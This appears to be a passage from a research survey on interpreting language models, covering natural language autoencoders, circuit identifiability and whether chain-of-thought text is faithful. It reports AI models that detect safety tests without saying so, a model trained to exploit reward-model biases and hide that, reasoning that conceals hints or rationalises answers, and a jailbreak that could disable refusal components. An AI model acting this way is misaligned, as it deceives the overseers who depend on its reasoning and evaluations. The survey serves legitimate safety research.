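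Training does remove some kinds of falsehood. Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every explanation in the warm start, and it disappeared within 100 training steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. Training therefore penalises useless text, whether true or false, but can keep a falsehood that varies systematically with the activation.

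*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured the difference between identifying an activation and describing it truthfully. Across 40 conversations, a scoring model compared the true account of an activation with eight alternatives. The true account scored higher than all 320 accounts of other activations. Against fluent alternatives with one, two or four claims falsified, it scored higher only 56–64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

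### Which claims are more reliable?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the explanations contained many false claims about the input, often called confabulations, and that their rate stayed roughly flat during training. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the explanation named a source that the text didn't mention. The false claims are usually related to the text's subject, so the researchers advise reading explanations for their themes. In the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about other details, according to figures that Zhang and Turner cite.

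Claims that recur in the explanations of neighbouring positions are also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harms the reconstructor's output more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to check a single claim.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) got a worse result on three open models, where confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. They also tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' explanations were unsupported or contradicted by the text. The explanations were still informative, because a language model given only the explanations could pick the real continuation of the text from ten candidates more than 96% of the time.

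A claim with no support in the text so far can still be true, because it may correctly describe what the model predicts will come next. All these checks are limited to comparing explanations with the input. Readers mostly want to know what the model is doing with the input, which the text doesn't show. The advice about themes and repetition may also apply to claims about the model's reasoning, but nobody has established that it does.

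### Steering a model with an edited explanation

One way to test claims about the model itself is to edit an explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a line of verse ending in "grab it", which it usually followed with a line ending in "rabbit". The explanation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two reconstructions, Δ, to the real activation:

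h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. With a strong enough change, the model stopped using "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". This worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. Replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it did work on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a different layer.

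The edit may have succeeded just because it put the idea of a mouse into the network. A second experiment partly addresses this worry. The user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers edited the explanation only by replacing the reward for even numbers with a penalty. Steering with the difference between the two versions made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did.

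This is good evidence that the reconstructor can turn a phrase into a direction that affects the model in a related way, but weaker evidence that the original explanation was right. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that the added vector may work like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. The state it changes could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain answer. An intervention can change the output as predicted without confirming the explanation that suggested it, as with the dormant pathway that Makelov and colleagues found.

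### Unverbalised awareness of being tested

Safety tests are less useful if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but a model might represent this suspicion internally without writing it down. In one simulated test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to replace it, and didn't. Its reasoning text never mentioned a test, but a text explanation of its activations described the situation as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

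Nobody can directly observe whether the model represents the situation as a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure of this awareness changed as they expected. They took explanations at 50 random positions in each response and counted the response as showing awareness if an automatic grader flagged at least one. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations.

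The researchers first compared tests with real use. The measure was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the models' written text never expressed awareness of being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement of the method, reports that the measure was 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on a popular set of programming problems and less than 1% in ordinary use of Claude. The researchers then steered the model towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, and the measure rose or fell to match on all six evaluations they tried. Finally, they made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on all of them, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

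These results support comparisons between conditions, even though many sentences in the explanations are false. Suppose the verbaliser wrongly mentions testing for 3% of responses in both conditions. If the share of responses flagged for testing rose from 5% in one condition to 25% in the other, that would still show that something about the model's state had changed, but nobody could tell which flags were mistakes. The comparison assumes that the verbaliser makes this mistake equally often in both conditions, which may be false if test prompts contain more words that make it write about tests. The steering experiment helps address this problem because it changes the model's activations while keeping the prompt the same.

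The measure may not detect a belief about being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a representation of artificial prompts or benchmark formatting could rise and fall in the same way. A score of 20% also doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being in a test.

A low score isn't reassuring either, because an explanation that omits something is poor evidence that the model doesn't represent it. On the blackmail test, the score was lower than the rate at which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test. The 50 random positions often missed the relevant passage, and even explanations taken right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

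### Do the explanations help investigators?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues next tried the method on a model whose hidden motive was already known. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on fabricated documents about supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. The model then learned to exploit these biases and to conceal this. An AI agent had to discover the motive behind the model's odd behaviour.

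According to Anthropic, when the agent had no access to the training data, it succeeded 12–15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even with other interpretability tools. A false sentence from the autoencoder does less harm here, because the agent can treat it as a lead and question the model further. But the autoencoder didn't help when the agent could search the pretraining documents, since searching for "reward model" quickly found the fabricated ones. An autoencoder trained on a later layer revealed individual biases but not the motive connecting them.

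*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the original work on autoencoders, reports less encouraging results from a test on ordinary behaviour. An AI agent had to predict whether a change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model misdescribed it only once in 30 attempts.

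The agent could read the conversation, and in some versions of the test it could also use an autoencoder, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions on either of the two main models. The autoencoder's text usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but it explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the changes that affected behaviour.

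The two results are compatible. A hidden motive introduced by special training can stand out in an explanation because nothing in the prompt concerns it. When the cause is in an ordinary prompt, a description that repeats the prompt's themes doesn't identify which part is the cause. The agent in the prediction test also couldn't run its own interventions, because changing the prompt would have revealed the answer.

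Karvonen and colleagues also question how much autoencoders add as a source of ideas. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Autoencoder explanations that mentioned Russian led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training data, in which prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not. Two older Claude models were given a description of the behaviour and asked to explain it. One named the same cause among its first three guesses in 6 of 10 attempts, and the other did so in all 10. An investigator could therefore have thought of the cause without an autoencoder, although the explanations may still have helped to pick it out from other possible causes.

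### Attempts to reduce confabulation

Lek and colleagues think part of the problem is that the reconstructor makes a single guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The description "horizontal" is true and rules out two of the four, but left and right cancel out, so the reconstructor's best guess is no better than before and the verbaliser gets no reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation. If the copy is about as close to "right" as to "up", the word "horizontal" lets the reconstructor choose "right", and the verbaliser gets a reward.

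With Flow-NLA, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell on all three models, from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for Apertus. The explanations remained about as useful for answering questions about the text. But most claims were still unsupported or contradicted, and neither the old reward nor the new one requires claims to be true.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewarded truth directly. A language model compared each explanation with the text and several possible continuations, and gave higher scores for specific, correct claims. Using this reward throughout training made the explanations vague, but using it only briefly at the end made their claims about the text substantially more accurate with little loss of detail. The scores ignored claims about the explained model's internal state,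 because the scoring model could not check them. The reward could therefore make an explanation more convincing without making these claims, its most important ones, more reliable.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) proposes to train the model under study so that people can verify explanations of its activations claim by claim. It too leaves aside whether those explanations describe the model's later computation.

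Bazzani and Mossing devised two tests that concern the model itself. In one, they gave Qwen3-8B tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some explanations of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records", while the false-alarm rate on honest transcripts was about 1%. The results varied too much between training runs to show which version of the autoencoder was best. In the other test, a language model used the explanations to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Its performance improved early in training, but neither further training nor the changes to the method improved it further.

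## When several explanations fit the same network

LIME and SHAP often explain the same prediction differently, and users have no good way to choose between them. Researchers who study a network's internals can run many more tests because they can intervene on its components, but more than one explanation may still pass. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions determine a single value for it. Similarly, an explanation is identifiable if the evidence and the criteria for a valid explanation leave only one. Otherwise, a researcher who reports one explanation may have picked it arbitrarily from many that pass the same tests.

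### Two kinds of multiplicity

Two networks can do a task equally well in different ways. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) devised six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four procedures sort the list first, and two rely on counting. They built 100 transformers for each procedure, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate. The procedure a transformer used could be identified from its activations but not from its accuracy. Their method estimates whether two networks work the same way without first determining how either one works. On the name task from the GPT-2 small study, the average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and only 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

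Rudin's Rashomon set consists of different models that fit the same data about equally well. Their variety doesn't prevent us from explaining any one network. The harder case is a single network with several explanations that can't all be right. Two explanations can both be right if one is more detailed than the other, or if they concern different behaviours. They conflict if they attribute the same behaviour to different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

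### Exhaustive search in a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicting explanations of the same network, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1, but other combinations of logical steps give the same answers.

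The researchers tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit with a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. They found 45,543 complete sets of labels, an average of about 536 per circuit.

The number is large partly because an activation can take many values, while a logical operation gives only 0 or 1, so someone has to choose a cut-off. With a low cut-off, one neuron in a circuit from another XOR network indicates whether the two inputs are equal, and the output neuron reverses its answer. With a higher cut-off, the same neuron indicates whether both inputs are 1, and the final answer comes from the neuron next to it. Both accounts match the activations, but they differ on which neuron supplies the answer.

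The total overstates the disagreement because some sets of labels differ only in how a neuron would respond to a combination of earlier values that never occurs. This search also didn't test the labels by intervening on individual neurons.

A second search used causal abstraction, in which an algorithm explains a network if the network's states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that the two respond alike to interventions. To test a mapping, researchers take the activations that represent a variable in one run, patch them into another run, and check whether the output matches the algorithm's output when its variable is copied in the same way. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which the outputs match. For the first XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each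 algorithm, so conflicting explanations passed every interchange test.

The problem grew with the size of the network. When the researchers enlarged the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't solve this problem either.

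Frontier models are very different from these networks, and one result suggests that the problem could be less severe in them. Networks that learned several logical operations at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four operations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. But a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

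### Mappings that do the work themselves

The choice of mapping matters a great deal in causal abstraction. A mapping φ rewrites an activation as an equally long list of new numbers, some of which represent the algorithm's variable. An intervention copies those numbers from one input's list to another's, then applies the inverse, φ⁻¹, to turn the edited list back into an activation. Most researchers allow only linear mappings, which amount to rotating the activation. Patching a single direction, as Makelov and colleagues did, is a simple case.

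The definition of causal abstraction does not require the mapping φ to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task is a perfect abstraction of any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that each layer's activations still distinguish every possible input, and that some activation at each layer would produce each possible output. An unrestricted mapping can then recover the whole input from the activation, compute the algorithm's variable from it, and select an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The interventions succeed because the mapping itself does the algorithm's computation.

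The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues also tested networks with random weights, which couldn't do it. They reused the name task, with a simple algorithm whose single variable records whether the first or second person mentioned is giving something away. The algorithm then outputs the other person's name. They trained non-linear mappings between this algorithm and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The mappings reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, even for the models with random weights.

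An obvious reply is to restrict the mappings, for instance to linear ones. These came close to perfect accuracy only for the fully trained model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's performance. This makes them look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that intuition formally. There is good evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, so a linear mapping could miss a real mechanism. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests they too may have learned part of the task.

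Testing on new cases is another safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, apparently because it had learned something about particular names instead of a general mechanism. Researchers can therefore reject many spurious mappings by checking whether they generalise, although a mapping that generalises may still not be the only one.

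### Do language models have the same problem?

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but researchers can check whether repeating an analysis gives the same result. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that determines the starting weights. They matched features between the two autoencoders and counted a matched feature as shared if the encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

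By this measure, two autoencoders for a layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their roughly 33,000 features. Two for Llama 3 8B, a larger model, shared 30% of about 131,000. When the researchers trained nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

Some of these unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict fairly accurately when the feature would be active. So an autoencoder can miss a recognisable concept that another, started from different random numbers, would have found. Overlap depends on the design, and earlier studies found that more than 90% of features recurred in smaller autoencoders of an older type. But overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose added more features, so larger dictionaries did not converge on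 a single list. They conclude that a dictionary of features is a useful way of dividing up activations, not a complete inventory of what the model uses. A developer who finds no "deception" feature therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't represent deception.

Groups of neurons can also be interchangeable. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested three small language models on questions that require two facts. The answer to one riddle is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*, but the model must first identify the main character, Simba. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" into a run on the riddle. This usually made the models prefer "Simba" to "Scar", or the equivalent for other riddles.

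Twelve neurons have only 4,096 possible subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. He found these alternatives by comparing the scores of the two answers, and did not confirm them by having the models write out a reply. The two findings don't conflict, because each subset can change the answer, but it would be a mistake to find one subset and call it the mechanism.

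### Explanations as answers to chosen questions

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "activity" related to the people's emotions. They had run so many statistical comparisons that some gave positive results by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar weakness, since many of its methods produce plausible explanations of random networks. It proposes treating explanations as statistical estimates.

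On this account, every explanation is a surrogate, including a circuit made of the network's own parts, because people use it in place of the full network to answer certain questions. A question might be what the network will output for a given input, or what would happen if someone switched off a component. Researchers have to specify which questions matter, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they measure errors. The error of an explanation e is then

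L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where q ranges over the chosen questions and D measures the difference between the two answers. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error.

Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either component is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces every output, and so does one containing only B. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size. But if only B mattered, setting A to 1 when the input is 0 would leave the output at 0, and it actually becomes 1. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that only A matters. After both interventions, only the correct explanation, which includes both components, remains.

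Adding questions can shrink the set of explanations that answer every question perfectly, but never enlarge it. Researchers can also limit the kinds of explanation they consider, for example by allowing only linear mappings, but they should present this limit as an assumption. *The Dead Salmons* also recommends stating the questions in advance and, if several explanations remain, reporting all of them. Researchers could still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, but readers would be able to see that choice.

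The proposal also includes a test for false discoveries. Researchers apply the same method to B versions of the network with random weights and calculate

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

A small p-value means that a random network would seldom produce such a good score. In one trial, linear probes used the activations of BERT, an early language model, to predict whether film reviews were positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. Much of the information was probably already in the words. A comparison with guessing alone would therefore have been misleading, though BERT may still have learned something about sentiment.

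Such tests can reject an explanation, but two conflicting explanations may both pass. Some researchers believe that a network implements one particular algorithm and want to find it. The statistical account is compatible with that belief, but they still need evidence that distinguishes that algorithm from the alternatives.

### When several explanations are good enough

Another reply is that it may not matter which explanation of a network people use if they all agree on everything that people need to predict or control. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

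Some evidence suggests that this happens in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task of copying a sequence of words. The circuits looked different depending on whether the words were common or rare, but connections found only with common words also helped with rare ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the model's circuits achieved at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Different circuits therefore don't necessarily indicate different mechanisms.

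Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found much less agreement when he varied the method of analysis instead of the words. He ran automated searches for the circuit GPT-2 small uses on the name task, with thousands of combinations of settings from published software. He then converted each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. Pairs of analyses gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers, and the next most common to a few components, mainly in late layers.

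Much of this disagreement came from the size of the circuits. When Mahale compared only the layers that circuits of the same size pointed to, the figure fell to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits. Many of the circuits were also poor explanations. The worst group got only about half of the sentences right. In the best group, circuits were about 95% accurate and any two agreed on 92% of sentences, but they seldom failed on the same sentences. They might be interchangeable for predicting typical behaviour, but not for finding the cases where the model goes wrong. His results come from one task on one small model.

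Explanations can also agree on every test so far but differ on one that matters for safety. For example, a model might refuse dangerous requests, with components A, B and C active whenever it does. One explanation is that the model refuses if A or B is active, and that C is a by-product. Another is that it refuses if any of the three is active. When researchers switch off one component at a time, the model still refuses every dangerous request, as both explanations predict.

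There are eight ways to leave three components on or switch them off during a dangerous request, and the explanations disagree about only one of them:

| Components switched off | Refuses if A or B is active | Refuses if A, B or C is active |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refuses | Refuses |
| Any one | Refuses | Refuses |
| A and B | Complies | Refuses |
| A and C, or B and C | Refuses | Refuses |
| All three | Complies | Complies |

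If a jailbreak suppresses A and B but leaves C active, the model is unsafe under the first explanation and safe under the second. The researchers could find out which explanation is right by switching off A and B together or by activating C during a harmless request, but not by repeating the original tests on another million dangerous requests.

That is easy to see with three components, but GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible groups of three attention heads. Researchers can test the combinations they have reason to worry about, though they may not know in advance which ones those are.

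## Whether reasoning text describes the computation or rationalises it

Nobody can test every combination of components in a large network, so reading the model's chain of thought is an appealing alternative. Unlike a surrogate, which has no effect on the lender's model, this text can affect the decision it is supposed to explain. The model takes its own words as input as it writes, so each one can influence what follows, and deleting a line may change the answer.

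Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, showed that a model's answer can depend on its written reasoning. In one example, 30% of an imaginary population own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the model had to choose the percentage of the population that own at least four. It wrote that 24% of 30% is 7.2% and chose that option. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the written working, the model continued by calculating 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. The question still gave the correct figure, so the new answer came from the altered text.

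In other cases the text justifies an answer the model had already reached. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for unfaithful reasoning, calls this post-hoc reasoning and distinguishes it from spurious reasoning, whose steps look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or the answer. There is also a mixed case, in which something the text omits determines what the text says, and the text then determines the answer.

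### Two cases from inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) uses attribution graphs to compare Haiku's explanations with its internal computation. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one route through the network estimates that the sum is near 92, and a parallel route works out that the last digit is 5. Together they give 95. When researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, its reply described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, but the graph for its answer showed the two parallel routes.

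According to Anthropic, Haiku learned to describe arithmetic by imitating people's descriptions, but had to find its own way of doing arithmetic without writing out the steps. If so, it would probably have described carrying the 1 whatever method the network used. The insensitivity objection would then apply, because Haiku's explanation doesn't depend on the computation it describes. The case is good evidence that a model can be wrong about calculations it does without writing. It is weaker evidence about working that a model writes down and then uses, because Haiku gave its explanation only after it had answered.

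The other case does involve a chain of thought. The researchers gave Haiku a problem that required it to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have got 4 by hand. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied by 5 and arrived at 4. The graph indicated that it had worked backwards, dividing the user's answer by 5 to find an intermediate value that would produce that answer.

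To check this, the researchers suppressed the features for 4 and for dividing by 5, and Haiku became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, Haiku's working consistently ended at the new one. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, Haiku calculated the root correctly whatever the user suggested. So the same model can produce working that describes its computation on one problem and rationalisation on another, and the two read alike. The researchers chose these prompts with a good idea of what they would find, and the graph doesn't show why Haiku relied on the suggestion.

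The 0.8 in the text was also a real step, because Haiku used it in the multiplication that followed. This is an example of the mixed case, in which the text is both part of the computation and a rationalisation. An experiment that tests only whether the answer depends on the text can't detect this kind of rationalisation.

### Does the answer depend on the text?

Lanham and colleagues had a 175-billion-parameter assistant model write 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice tests. In one experiment, they cut each chain short after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from what was left. In another, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the model may have reached it before writing the part they removed or changed.

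The middle columns of this table give roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the different places where the researchers cut or altered the text:

| Test | Text cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
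| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| Easy science (ARC Easy) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

On the easy science questions, the model nearly always gave the same answer with or without the reasoning text, so the text was mostly after-the-fact justification. In algebra, the answers depended heavily on the text. In the logic test, the text affected many answers but barely improved accuracy, so greater dependence on the text doesn't always mean greater benefit from it.

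Two further experiments tested other ways the text could mislead. The first tested whether the model benefits from the extra computation that comes with a longer text, whatever the words are. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, accuracy didn't improve. The second tested whether the model hides information in its choice of words. Another model's paraphrase of the reasoning worked about as well as the original.

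Larger models depended less on their written reasoning in most of these tests, and models also depended on it less for easier addition problems. A model that can solve a problem without writing out the steps has less need to write them. Whether a task requires written reasoning therefore depends on the model, and a result from 2023 may not hold for a model that can do more without it.

A model may have used its written reasoning even if editing that reasoning leaves the answer unchanged. If someone deletes a step, the model may reach the same result another way. Something similar happened when Wang and colleagues removed the name mover heads from GPT-2 small: backup heads took over and the output hardly changed. If someone inserts a mistake, the model may read it and correct it.

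A model that has already settled on an answer can still give correct reasons for it, just as someone who remembers the conclusion of a proof can still write out the correct proof. Lanham and colleagues accept this, and argue only that we have less cause to believe reasoning that doesn't affect the answer. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models mostly gave the same answer with and without the text when they held a strong initial belief about the question, but that unfaithful reasoning was more common when that belief was weak. Low dependence on the text makes it possible that the stated reasons are wrong, but other evidence is needed to show that they are.

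### Does the text mention what changed the answer?

A more direct test is to add something to the prompt that changes the model's answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always in the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models then often chose the option in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The written reasoning never mentioned the position of the answers and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong options.

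The online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains the logic. If the question affected the answer only through the written reasoning, anything that changed the answer would have to show up in the text. The bias changed the answers but didn't appear in the text, so the question must also affect the answer in some other way. This argument assumes that the text stays roughly the same in every respect that matters, which later turned out to be its weak point.

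In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied a similar test to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer key in the question's metadata. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning texts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so they weren't just abbreviated. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, reports that they often wrote false justifications.

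Hint tests measure whether a model's reasoning text mentions an influence that the researchers already know about. If the text omits the hint, this supports the approximation objection, because the explanation leaves out something important. If it also contains an invented argument for the hinted answer, this supports the wrong-reasons objection. A long, careful argument may falsely reassure the reader, because it gives no sign that the model would have chosen differently without the hint.

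Newer models acknowledge hints more often on some versions of the test. Young gave 12 reasoning models with public weights, most from late 2025 or early 2026, 498 multiple-choice questions with the same six kinds of hint. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it.

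The absolute numbers depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in the earlier one. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Applying a different automatic classifier to the same texts raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

The study's differences between hints are more informative. Models were least open about social pressure: they acknowledged 79.4% of hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% of hints from a professor, and 35.5% of false claims that the model had given that answer before.

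A cruder check based on keywords found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. A developer who can read the reasoning may therefore learn why the model changed its answer when a user who sees only the final answer would not.

### Unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions

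People seldom include the answer in their prompts, so a hint test may exaggerate the problem or miss it elsewhere. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used pairs of ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and answered no. When they asked separately whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents, and again answered no. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

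The full study used 4,834 such pairs about films, places, books and similar subjects, with ten responses to each question. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general preference for yes or no on that kind of question. GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.5% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.4%. The rates were much lower for reasoning models, at 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

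Alternatively, rewording a question may change which facts the model recalls, and its stated reasoning may accurately reflect how it gets from those facts to an answer. Arcuschin and colleagues can't rule this out, but they have evidence against it. Models sometimes gave different release dates for the same film, with each date supporting the answer given. The researchers could also use probes to partly detect the bias towards yes or no in the model's activations before any reasoning began.

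These results support the wrong-reasons objection without relying on a planted hint, though the effect is rare in reasoning models. The test finds only one kind of unfaithfulness, since a model that applied the same hidden reason to both questions would pass. Arcuschin and colleagues describe their measure as necessary but not sufficient for faithful reasoning. They also found that models made unacknowledged illogical leaps to the correct answer on difficult mathematics problems. In a separate conversation, the same models classified those steps as illogical.

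Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, showed a second model one case, such as a patient's medical record, along with the first model's answer. The second model then had to predict the first model's answer for a similar patient. If its accuracy is a₀ without the reasoning text and a₁ with it, the score is

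(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀).

If the reasoning text raises prediction accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.3, because the text removes 30% of the errors. Lewis-Lim and colleagues call this score faithfulness, but it is closer to output agreement, since it measures how well the text helps predict answers, not whether it describes the computation correctly.

Three small reasoning models scored between 0.30 and 0.38, so their texts were useful on average. But when the first model's answer differed between the two patients, the text made the second model's predictions 2 to 3 percentage points worse. The text gave the reasons for one answer but was a poor basis for predicting what would change it.

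The researchers then trained the models to reason more briefly, and in one case the model's explanation no longer matched its predictions. Before this training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes almost entirely from patients' glucose levels, and its reasoning gave glucose as the deciding factor. Afterwards it predicted diabetes for about half of the patients with prediabetic glucose and a quarter of those with normal glucose, but its reasoning still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. The score on this task fell from 0.77 to 0.12. This is perhaps the clearest support for the insensitivity objection, because the model's stated reason stayed the same when its behaviour changed.

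### The case against chain of thought as explanation

Barez and colleagues draw on the earlier experiments to argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treat the chains as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medicine. In their example, a self-driving car detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign. If engineers read in its reasoning that there are no obstacles ahead, they may look for a fault in detection when the fault is in classification.

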